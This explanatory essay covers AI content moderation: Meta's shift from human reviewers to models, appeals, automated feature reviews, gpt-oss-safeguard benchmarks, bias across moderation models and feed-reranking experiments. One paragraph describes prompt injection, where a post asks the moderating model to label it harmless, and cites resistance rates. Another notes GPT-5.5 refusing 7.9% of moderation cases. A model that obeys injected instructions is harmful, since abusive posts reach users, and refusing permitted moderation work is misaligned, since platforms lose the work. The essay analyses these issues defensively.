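The test can show that a model applies Meta's reading of the rules more consistently than the average reviewer. People outside the company would have to judge a random sample of decisions to find out whether that reading makes sense to the people who wrote the posts. These judges would need to speak the languages involved, and they shouldn't know whether a person or a model made each decision.

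Meta says it also plans to use AI to help estimate prevalence, starting with its next reports. Changing who labels the samples can change this estimate even if nothing on the platform changes. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow. A similar rise or fall when models take over the labelling would make it difficult to isolate the effect of replacing the reviewers.

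If the model that enforces a rule and the model that measures prevalence miss the same kind of harm, that harm won't appear in the review queue or the statistics. Pinterest guards against this by checking its labelling model against human judgments. Meta says that people will keep evaluating its models, which could serve the same purpose if the evaluators label posts before seeing the model's answer.

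### What employees and users report

On 25 November 2026, The Guardian published interviews with anonymous Meta employees, who described moderation by "skeleton teams". Summaries of the interviews differ on how far Meta had cut these teams. Dupré writes that some had two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae gives a half or a third. One employee had tried several times to contact certain teams about a problem, then learned that Meta had disbanded them.

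The employees said the models misread context outside English and often take down posts that should stay up. They said each error now reaches more users because the models work much faster than people. Some of the Financial Times' sources had made similar complaints in June. According to Heise, they thought Meta was moving too quickly and lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta disputes this.

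The employees and the company could both be right about accuracy, because accuracy can improve overall while getting worse for some groups. Suppose reviewers made 1,000 mistakes on a test set, 900 on posts in English and 100 on posts in other languages. If the models made 720 mistakes in English (20% fewer) and 150 in other languages (50% more), the total would still fall by 13%, to 870. Meta could rule this out by publishing its results for each language.

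A few anonymous employees can't establish an error rate, and they have reason to be critical because colleagues have lost their jobs. They are better placed to describe staffing and internal procedures, and their account of these fits the cuts Meta announced in March. Meta itself has reported that a bug in its automation more than doubled its false positives for what it calls a very brief period in late 2025. It hasn't disclosed whether the bug involved a language model.

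Critics also cite counts from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 cases on Meta's platforms in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it recorded 657 cases across all platforms, of which 514 were on Meta's, according to Infobae. The group was therefore recording cases on Meta's platforms nearly five times as fast as in the previous year. Some news reports compare the 210 cases directly with the 657, although the second number covers all platforms.

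The increase may reflect more wrongful removals, but it could also mean that more people had heard of the group or that the group had searched harder. The group hasn't shown that each decision was wrong or that a model made it. Its 514 cases are also very few compared with Meta's ceiling for wrongful removals, 0.1% of what people post, which would allow up to 100 million for every 100 billion posts. We can't tell from these cases whether the rate of wrongful removals has gone up or down, although they may still reveal a pattern worth investigating.

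Meta replied to The Guardian that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms, and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless. It repeated its test results and pointed out that users can appeal.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, accepts part of the company's case. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board says the plan could bring fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and better moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly. It also calls the plan "not without risk" and asks Meta to gather more data, disclose what its assessments find and accept independent oversight during the transition. Publishing the test results by language and type of rule would meet part of this request and address the employees' main complaint.

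### Appeals and the decisions people keep

Meta says that people will still write its policies, train and evaluate its models, and make the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

For decisions about single posts, Meta says only that users can still appeal, without saying whether a person or a model will review the appeal. People have usually handled appeals until now, according to Ekonomichna Pravda. If Meta gave appeals to a model as well, users could get the same answer for the same reason. Employees told The Guardian that it has already become much harder to reach someone who can reverse a decision, even for users who know someone at the company. In Repro Uncensored's records, only 98 of 296 reported appeals have a documented answer, and it is unclear whether people wrote those answers.

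Users' complaints also raise doubts about Meta's assurance on disabled accounts. On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It received more than 750 usable public comments, many from people who had lost accounts. Some said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said that they couldn't appeal, or that a machine seemed to have decided their appeal too. The Board can't take up such complaints as cases. The comments don't prove what happened inside Meta, but they show how little many users could find out about a decision that had made them lose their contacts or their business.

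The case itself concerned the opposite mistake, a failure to remove threats. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta didn't review either threat promptly. It found them and disabled the account only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, who had to escalate the matter twice. The Board agreed with the ban but noted that a target without such connections would have had no recourse.

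Meta disabled that account in 2025, before the expansion announced in March 2026, so the delay isn't evidence against the new models. A good model might have caught the threats sooner. But the journalist got help by bypassing the normal process and contacting people inside the company, and the employees who spoke to The Guardian say this route is disappearing.

The Board said that companies disabling accounts should tell users the detailed reasons and what part automation played, let them explain in writing why they are appealing, and give borderline cases priority for human review. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, although news reports called these principles recommendations. Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update after reviewing it, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Users in the European Union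 also have legal rights of appeal that don't depend on Meta's agreement.

Meta is also giving more of its user support to an AI assistant, which can explain why the company removed a post, set out the options for appeal and reset passwords. Giving such a system power over accounts creates its own risks. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* describes one such case from 2026.

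### Automated reviews of new features

Meta is also automating the reviews it carries out before releasing new features. Risk assessors used to check proposed changes to its apps for risks to privacy, young people or public debate, and product teams needed their approval to launch them. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, AI gives an instant evaluation and recommendations, according to Particle.news' *Meta to automate 90% of risk assessments and launch AI ad tools*.

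A mistake in reviewing a feature can affect more people than a mistake in moderation, where the harm is mostly limited to the misjudged post and others like it. If a model approves a feature that lets strangers see where teenagers are, everyone who uses the feature is exposed. Moderators can do little about it because no post has broken a rule, and users can't appeal because they don't know that a review took place.

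Meta says that people will still assess new or complex cases. This is sensible if the other 90% are routine, such as moving a button. Deciding which changes are routine is the difficult step. A product team may in good faith see a new way of suggesting friends as a small improvement, while someone who has worked on stalking would want to look at it closely. If the team's description or a model's initial classification determines whether a person reviews the change, that specialist may never hear of it.

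Product developers at Meta welcomed the change because it lets them release updates sooner, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2025). A former Meta executive warned that faster launches with less scrutiny and opposition would create higher risks. Product teams gain from launching features, and part of the assessors' job was to oppose them. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation from 2020 to 2022, thought some streamlining could help but that the quality of review would inevitably suffer if Meta pushed it too far (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

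The public evidence on these reviews consists of assurances from Meta and warnings from people who have worked there, and neither includes error rates. Meta said it would keep more manual oversight for its European operations, which fall under the EU's Digital Services Act. This suggests that outside rules can slow the replacement of human reviewers.

### Who gains and who pays

Meta would save money by replacing human reviewers even if the models were somewhat worse. Suppose, with invented prices, that a human review costs 50 cents and a model's review costs one cent. Handing a million reviews to the model would save $490,000. If the model wrongly removed 10,000 more posts than people would have, each mistake would have to cost Meta more than $49 on average before the company lost money. A wrongful removal rarely costs the platform anywhere near that much, because most users just post something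 else. A small shop that sells through Instagram could lose far more than $49 if it lost its account for a week.

The example shows why Meta's willingness to use its models is weak evidence that they are better, though it doesn't show that they are worse. Meta denies that cost is the motive, but its other plans make it hard to believe that savings played no part. In early 2026, Meta explored cutting many teams by up to 60% and giving much of their work to AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which retells a Reuters investigation. Arise News reports that Meta confirmed the project and described cost reduction as one of its aims.

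The outcome of that project is also a reason to be cautious about replacing people before the technology is ready. Internal data reportedly showed that the agents weren't raising productivity as much as expected. Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce in May but cancelled a second round planned for November. The agents were for office work, so the result doesn't directly apply to models that judge posts.

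Missed violations mostly harm third parties, such as the journalist in the Oversight Board's case or people who lose money to a scam. Meta has more reason to address some of these harms than others. Scams and fake celebrities damage trust in its advertising, and the company reports detailed progress against both. Users who are abused in a language with few advertisers have less effect on Meta's income. Coverage of languages used by 98% of people online helps these users only if the models judge content in those languages well.

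Meta plans to give repetitive reviews of graphic content to its models. This would benefit human reviewers by sparing them some of the worst material on the internet, but many of them will lose their income, starting with contractors. Meta's decision to end its contract with Telus International in Barcelona affected 2,059 workers, according to a Spanish union cited by Báo Gia Lai. People who label data for AI systems face similar cuts. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 annotators in Kenya lost their jobs after Meta abruptly ended a major contract in February 2026.

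TikTok has also cut moderation staff while expanding automation, though it has moved some of the work to other offices. In July 2025, moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace a team of about 150. A month later, TikTok put several hundred trust and safety jobs in Britain at risk and planned to concentrate the work in fewer places. It said at the time that automation accounted for more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. Like Meta's share of replaced review requests, this figure measures the amount of automated work but not its accuracy.

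Some reviewers will still see disturbing material after automation, because people will have to label examples of new kinds of abuse, check samples of the models' decisions and judge the cases that the models refer to them. As models take over the easy cases, the remaining reviewers may spend more of their time on the hardest and most upsetting ones. Meta says it will strengthen its own specialised teams for this work. Those teams will also have to notice when the models are wrong, and they'll have fewer new human decisions to check the models against.

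## Written policies as instructions to a model: gpt-oss-safeguard and its predecessors

Older classifiers learned a platform's rules from thousands of labelled posts. A platform that gives its reviewers' work to a language model can instead write the rules in the prompt, an approach called policy as prompt. It can then change what it removes by editing a sentence.

### GPT-4 and the experts' examples

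OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early version of the method. Policy experts write a rule, then pick and label a small number of example posts. GPT-4 labels the same posts from the rule alone. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels and look for ambiguous wording in the rule. They clarify the rule and repeat the test until they are satisfied. In an example from Search Engine Journal, a reviewer had labelled content as promoting non-violent harm, while GPT-4 classified it as not breaking OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour.

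OpenAI said this cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. But the method only finds ambiguities that lead the expert and the model to different answers. It can also lead to overfitting. After several rounds of edits, GPT-4 may label all fifty examples correctly only because the experts have fitted the rule to them, so the experts need to test it on new examples.

In a comparison by OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, GPT-4 was about as good as lightly trained reviewers. Well-trained reviewers beat it in every area tested, though often not by much. Outside tests from the same period were less favourable. *Watch Your Language* (2023) found that GPT-3.5, an older model, was 64% accurate at applying the rules of Reddit communities, compared with 86% for an existing moderation tool. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) cites a test on nine Reddit communities in which a model given their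 rules recognised 92% of permitted posts but only 43% of violations. These models are long out of date, and none was specially trained for the task.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two text-only models trained specifically to apply written policies. Anyone can download, modify and run them (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The smaller model has 21 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network), of which 3.6 billion are active at a time, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. The larger model has 117 billion parameters.

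The model takes two inputs, a policy and the content to judge. It reasons through the policy in writing, then answers in the format the platform requested, such as a bare 0 or 1, or a label with the rule number, a confidence level and a short justification. Platforms can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

This process still uses labelled examples. The released models follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. It learned from those labels to apply policies in general, so a platform with a new rule can start without thousands of labels of its own.

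OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples close to the borderline. It also advises policy writers to avoid words such as "usually", state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400–600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. A token is a word or part of a word, and 600 tokens are roughly 450 English words. The hate speech section of Facebook's public rules is more than three times that length, so a platform with similar rules would have to compress them or split them up to stay within the suggested range.

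### OpenAI's test results and advice

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for one internal test and two tests on public datasets. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The other two tests are scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most violations and raises few false alarms.

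| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The extra training seems to help far more on the internal test than on the public ones, but the scoring may explain the difference. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies in each test. If there were ten and errors were independent, a model would score 46% by being right about each policy 93% of the time, and 32% by being right 89% of the time. That gain of three or four points per policy is close to the gains on the public datasets.

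OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models, so it suggests training one for more complex risks. For platforms that value label quality over speed, it recommends gpt-oss-safeguard where a harm is new or changing, where the distinctions are too subtle for a small classifier, or where the platform lacks examples.

The other limit is computing power, because the model writes out its reasoning for every item. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power. For some kinds of content, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out what Safety Reasoner should examine. It tunes them to miss as little as possible, since the reasoning model never receives the violations they miss. If the small classifiers catch 95% of violations and the reasoning model catches 90% of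 those, together they catch 85.5%. OpenAI also sometimes lets content appear immediately and finishes checking it afterwards.

Putting the rule in a prompt creates a further weakness, because the model also receives the post as text, and the post can contain instructions. Someone might end a threat with a request to label it harmless. OpenAI tested a similar trick in a chat setting, where a user tried to make the model output a forbidden phrase. The larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller in 51%, both worse than before their extra training. These rates are low enough that a platform should try the attack on its own policy before relying on either model, although they don't measure moderation directly.

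### One rule and three posts

Suppose a forum wants to stop harassment of a religious minority, and "brell" is a slur, made up for this example, for members of that minority. The forum's rule is: "Remove posts that call a person or group by a slur. Allow posts that quote a slur to report or condemn it."

After complaints, the forum adds a few words to the second sentence so that it also allows posts "whose authors use the slur for their own group". The table shows the correct decision under each version.

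| Post | Original rule | Edited rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Get off this forum, you brell." | Remove | Remove |
| "A man at the bus stop called me a brell today." | Allow | Allow |
| "We brells are marching on Saturday. Come along!" | Remove | Allow |

The edit changes the decision about the march but not the others. It also creates a loophole, because "As a proud brell, I think brells should be kept out of schools" now seems to qualify, and the model can't check the author's religion from the text. The forum could exclude posts that attack the group, whoever writes them, or send doubtful claims of membership to a reviewer. Either fix makes the rule longer and adds a condition that the model has to weigh against the others.

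### Tests of long and conditional rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models cope with such rules. It paired each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies. The simplest had about 16 rules that a model could judge separately. The next had about 29, including exceptions and extra conditions. The hardest had about 33 and used invented concepts, so that the model couldn't fall back on familiar ideas of safety. A model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually about six.

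| Share of cases exactly right | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Much of GPT-5.5's drop between the 16-rule and 29-rule columns may come from having more rules to judge. If errors were independent, getting all 16 right 54% of the time would take about 96% accuracy on each rule, and so would getting all 29 right 35% of the time. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy per rule really does decline, from 94% to 87%. When Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, its accuracy on the policies with exceptions was about 97%. The model can apply a rule but struggles to sort out a long policy by itself. Asking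 about each rule separately solves much of this problem but takes 29 runs instead of one.

The most common mistakes involve distinctions that the forum's rule depends on. Models matched a keyword without checking who was making the claim, and GPT-5.5 could treat a statement as the chatbot's own even when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. Models also applied exceptions because of one suggestive phrase, much as "proud brell" might trigger the forum's exception. GPT-5.5 refused to answer in 7.9% of cases, which Zhang and colleagues left out of its score. A moderation system has to judge unpleasant material, so it would need another way to decide those cases.

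Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, so results on real posts may differ. The answer key came from majority votes among models. Human experts agreed with it on over 90% of the cases they checked, so some of the recorded errors may be mistakes in the key.

Newer models are designed to avoid the problem of length. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree. The model first finds the branch that applies and then judges the case under that policy alone. Hu, Jing and colleagues report 93.1% accuracy in finding the branch, 93.7% in judging safety, and an average of 0.24 seconds for both steps. If the model chose the wrong branch, it would apply the wrong policy, however well it then reasoned.

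*AdaGuard* (2026) presents smaller models that keep the material under review in a marked, untrusted part of the input, separate from the policy. Its 4-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so a single accuracy figure is little help in predicting how well a model will apply a new set of rules. The figures for both systems come from their own developers, and both systems are designed mainly for checking AI agents.

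### Sensitivity to wording and format

The way a policy is written can change a model's decisions even when the rules stay the same. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify by giving GPT-4o-mini the same policies in several styles. They used 2,115 labelled texts, mostly playlist requests, some harmful and some harmless. Structured versions with sections and bullet points did best, and wordy ones did worst. Switching between plain text and data formats such as JSON also changed accuracy.

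Two versions of the prompt, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but gave different answers for some of the same texts. Two prompts that are each wrong about 21% of the time can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 42% of texts, depending on how much their errors overlap. A platform that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that nothing had changed, even if a small change in punctuation had caused some users' posts to be removed.

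Wordier phrasing of the same policy lowered accuracy, but adding facts and examples improved it on average, by amounts that varied by category. This is consistent with OpenAI's advice to keep policies short and include borderline examples.

### Different models, different groups

The choice of model can matter more than the wording. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million English sentences. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, usually, a call to action. Changing only the group's name showed how each system treated the same insult against different groups.

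On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94, while Google's Perspective API gave them 0.51. Scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 for sentences about Christians and from 0.42 to 0.94 for sentences about "woke people". Averaged over all systems, insults based on sexual orientation scored 0.82 and those based on race 0.79, compared with 0.58 for class and 0.56 for education. The systems also disagreed more about class and education. Protection from insults about being poor or uneducated therefore depends more on which model a platform uses.

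A score of 0.6 may mean different things in two systems, so part of this spread reflects different scales. However, the score at which the general language models classified a sentence as hateful also varied with the group it concerned.

The systems disagreed most clearly on friendly sentences containing slurs. For praise that used slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude would probably remove the announcement of the brells' march, and OpenAI's service would leave it up. Mistral's service scored even positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, apparently because it reacts to the group's name.

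Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to learn what each one classifies as hate by default. A precise rule should make the models' answers more similar, but the defaults still matter wherever a rule leaves room for interpretation. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that these defaults reflect each model's training data and the values its developers trained it to follow. The study also used artificial sentences, and developers have since replaced several of the models it tested.

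A model's verdict can depend as much on who is writing as on whom they write about. Fasching and Lelkes cite research in which automated systems disproportionately penalised African American English. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examines this by adding explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to a text before a model classifies it. Any platform can run such a test on its own policy, since the verdict shouldn't change when only the speaker's apparent ethnicity does.

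For languages with little training data, the evidence on gpt-oss-safeguard is indirect. OpenAI tested it on general knowledge in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI points out that this test doesn't measure how well the model classifies content under a policy. Still, a model that answers far fewer questions correctly in Yoruba than in Spanish is unlikely to judge sarcasm as well in Yoruba.

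### When many platforms use one model

If platforms converged on one model, they would disagree much less, and an author whose post was removed from one would have less chance of a different decision elsewhere. If three platforms each wrongly remove 10% of a certain kind of harmless post, and their errors are independent, all three will remove a given post 0.1% of the time. If they run the same model with similar rules, and it repeats its mistakes, all three will remove it up to 10% of the time. Each platform still makes the same number of wrongful removals, but they now affect the same people on every platform.

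Platforms that share a model also tend to miss the same violations. A harasser who finds a phrasing that the model doesn't flag can use it on every platform. Different policies reduce the overlap but don't remove it, because a model that misinterprets a dialect will do so under any policy. Different models can share errors as well. For example, OpenAI's 2023 workflow includes an option to train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels, which would pass on GPT-4's mistakes.

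Palla and colleagues expect policies to converge, because platforms may drop nuanced rules if models handle simple ones best. They compare this to American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a common code pushed local stations towards mainstream norms. They offer no measurements to support this warning, though OpenAI's advice to write short, explicit policies does favour simpler rules.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

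Dave Willner's case for using models starts from the premise that people moderate badly and inconsistently. OpenAI's 2023 post, which thanks him for his help, argues that reviewers interpret rules differently and take time to absorb changes, whereas a model applies an edited rule to the next post it reviews. The argument is strong when the model would replace hurried contractors with little training, whom GPT-4 already matched in 2023, but weaker when it would replace experienced reviewers.

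OpenAI also argues that models spare people from disturbing material, but people have to label the training data. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* cites a 2023 *Time* report that OpenAI had used a Kenyan contractor to label tens of thousands of items, some describing child abuse and torture.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to handing moderation to models, even if models were more accurate than people. They see moderation as a way for a community to govern itself, in which members argue over hard cases, revise the rules and hold someone responsible for decisions. They argue that volunteers who hand the cases to a model lose the practice that taught them what their community needs. Volunteers may also start writing rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret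 to stop people getting around it.

The forum's original rule illustrates the objection. A model that removed every reclaimed use of "brell" would have been perfectly consistent and, by the text of the rule, accurate. An accuracy score can't show that a rule is wrong if the rule defines the right answers. The forum changed the rule because members complained to someone with the power to change it.

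Models produce written reasons for their decisions, which many overworked reviewers never had time to write. But OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. Palla and colleagues add that after a bad decision it is hard to tell whether the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both were at fault. The user may have seen only the public rule, not the compressed version in the prompt.

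A commercial model receives instructions from its developer as well as the platform's policy. Neumann and colleagues describe "prompt stacks", in which the developer's instructions take priority over those of the company using the model. A platform that runs gpt-oss-safeguard on its own servers can write the top-level instructions itself, although OpenAI's training still shapes how the model interprets them.

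Lelkes, in an article by the Annenberg School for Communication, says private technology companies have come to decide what speech is allowed without any consistent standard. Publishing the exact prompt would partly address his criticism, since users could at least read the standard.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people's decisions, because a model can't take responsibility, but their argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A spam filter can't take responsibility either, and few people want a human to review every piece of spam. A company can answer for its model's decisions if it discloses the rule it applies, lets a person hear appeals and changes the rule when the appeals show a fault. But the critics are right that policy as prompt provides none of this by itself, and its low cost makes it tempting for companies to leave these measures out.

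### Testing every change

Many of the technical problems have known fixes. The most basic is a test set that experts have labelled without seeing the model's answers. Palla and colleagues recommend including a library of difficult cases, such as satire and references that only people from one region would understand.

A small test set can catch misunderstandings but can't establish that a model rarely removes harmless posts. If the model makes no mistakes on 1,000 permitted posts, its error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean three million wrongful removals among a billion permitted posts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the model would have to make no errors on about 30,000 permitted posts. Checking a random sample of the posts the live system has removed therefore takes less work, and it directly measures how many removals were wrong.

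Engineers should rerun the test set whenever anyone changes the prompt or the model, which is called regression testing. They need to compare individual decisions as well as overall accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions both get 900 of 1,000 test posts right, but 40 posts go from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. If 30 of the new errors are on posts containing reclaimed slurs, the change has moved errors onto one group without affecting the total. *Watch Your Language* observed that a model's moderation performance could change rapidly over time. Downloaded models like gpt-oss-safeguard have an advantage here because they stay the same until the platform replaces them.

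Palla and colleagues also propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of each change to the prompt and the reason for it. If removals of a certain kind jumped in March, an auditor could check the log to see whether the company had changed its policy that month or only the prompt's formatting.

Between tests, a platform can run two models, or two wordings of a policy, on the same posts and have experts judge a sample of the disagreements. At least one of the two is wrong in each disagreement, so every case the experts judge reveals an error. They should also judge some agreements. If two models agree on 9,500 of 10,000 posts and are both wrong about 2% of those, checking only the disagreements will miss 190 errors.

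### When to ask a person

OpenAI's guide advises sending ambiguous cases to manual review but lets platforms decide how uncertain a case must be to qualify. The cost comparison used for cascades gives a separate threshold for each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *R* the cost of a wrongful removal, *M* the cost of leaving a violation up and *H* the cost of a human review. For now, assume that reviewers are always right.

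Removing the post automatically has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. A review is worth paying for when both costs exceed *H*. The platform should therefore remove the post automatically if *p* is above 1 − *H*/*R*, leave it up if *p* is below *H*/*M*, and send it to a person if *p* is between those thresholds. The table uses invented prices of $0.50 for a review and $5 for a missed violation.

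| Cost of a wrongful removal | Leave up | Ask a person | Remove automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Below 10% | 10–50% | Above 50% |
| $10 | Below 10% | 10–95% | Above 95% |
| $500 | Below 10% | 10–99.9% | Above 99.9% |

The $1 row might suit a company that counts only its own losses from a deleted comment. The $500 row is closer to what losing its account could cost a shop.

Reviewers who make mistakes are worth consulting less often. If they are wrong in 10% of cases, the range for human review in the $10 row shrinks from 10–95% to about 27–89%. Better training for reviewers widens this range.

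The platform also needs a trustworthy value for *p*, which the model's report of "high" confidence doesn't provide. Experts have to check how often the model is right when it reports high confidence. If they examine 400 live posts that it has labelled as violations with high confidence and agree about 372, *p* is about 93%. That is below the 95% needed for automatic removal in the $10 row, so a person should review even these posts before they are removed. The platform has to repeat this check after changing the prompt or the model, because "high" may then correspond to a different probability.

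## Reordering feeds with language models to reduce hostility and harm

A language model that uses a written policy to decide which posts to remove can use a similar definition to decide how high to rank the rest. Researchers have tried this with political posts that stir up hatred without breaking any rule, conspiracy videos, and films that might distress someone in a mental health crisis. Most of these tests added a reranker to an ordinary recommender.

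### An experiment on X without X's help

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran the best-known test during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without X's involvement, and reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed on X as it loaded and sent it to the researchers' server. A program there picked out the political posts, a language model scored them, and the extension displayed the feed in its new order. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the method and results in detail.

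The model gave each political post one point for each of eight attitudes it expressed:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- social distance from the other side
- biased evaluation of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile if it scored at least four points. A post that only insulted the other party would score one point and keep its place in the feed. If it also called for violence against that party's voters, rejected any compromise with them and denied an established fact that favoured them, it would score four.

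The researchers ran two experiments in parallel. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved every hostile post so far down the feed that participants would see it only after a lot of scrolling. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted additional hostile posts, which the researchers took from other participants' feeds because they couldn't search all posts on X. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed. Both lasted ten days, and the extension changed no feeds for the first three days to establish a baseline.

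Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what participants viewed during the baseline days. The first experiment cut exposure to them by 91.2% relative to its control group, and the second raised it by 23.1%. The table shows the differences between the treated and control groups' answers, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
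| Warmth towards the other party, asked after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Feelings of calm and excitement didn't change, and the differences in anger and sadness no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with about three years of growth in Americans' dislike of the other party, which makes two points out of 100 sound large. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of seeing fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be almost zero or about twice the estimate. The two experiments together are better evidence, because they changed warmth in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if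 hostile posts had no effect. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarization, possibly because they changed feeds without regard to the posts' content. Piccardi and colleagues instead used a language model to identify the posts most likely to increase polarization.

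The effect may not be proportional to the number of posts moved. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile. The first experiment therefore removed about 15 hostile posts a day from view and the second added about four, yet the effects were similar in size. Perhaps people had grown used to the hostile posts in their own feeds and reacted more to unfamiliar ones. The margins of error are wide, so the similarity could also be due to chance.

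The study covers one week of treatment among Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer and already saw a fair amount of political content. It measured feelings after the experiment only once, the next day, so it can't show whether the warmth lasted beyond that.

### What calmer feeds cost in engagement

The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. The data can't support Piccardi and colleagues' conclusion that any effect on engagement would be small. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of the posts they viewed, 38% less than the control group's 0.74%. They liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96% in the control group. These differences could arise by chance in a study of this size, but they would matter a great deal to a platform if they were real. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in viewing time as significant, and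 an experiment with several hundred people can't detect a change that small.

Other experiments suggest a trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping users engaged. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements.

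The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested several alternative rankers on three platforms, with mixed results. Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the platforms, with Twitter as the exception. The organisers titled their summary *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. That title is fair for Twitter, but the results would not reassure the owners of the other two platforms.

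How much engagement a ranker loses by demoting hostile political posts probably depends on what replaces them. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranker may therefore lose little engagement by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones, but more by replacing them with non-political posts such as recipes.

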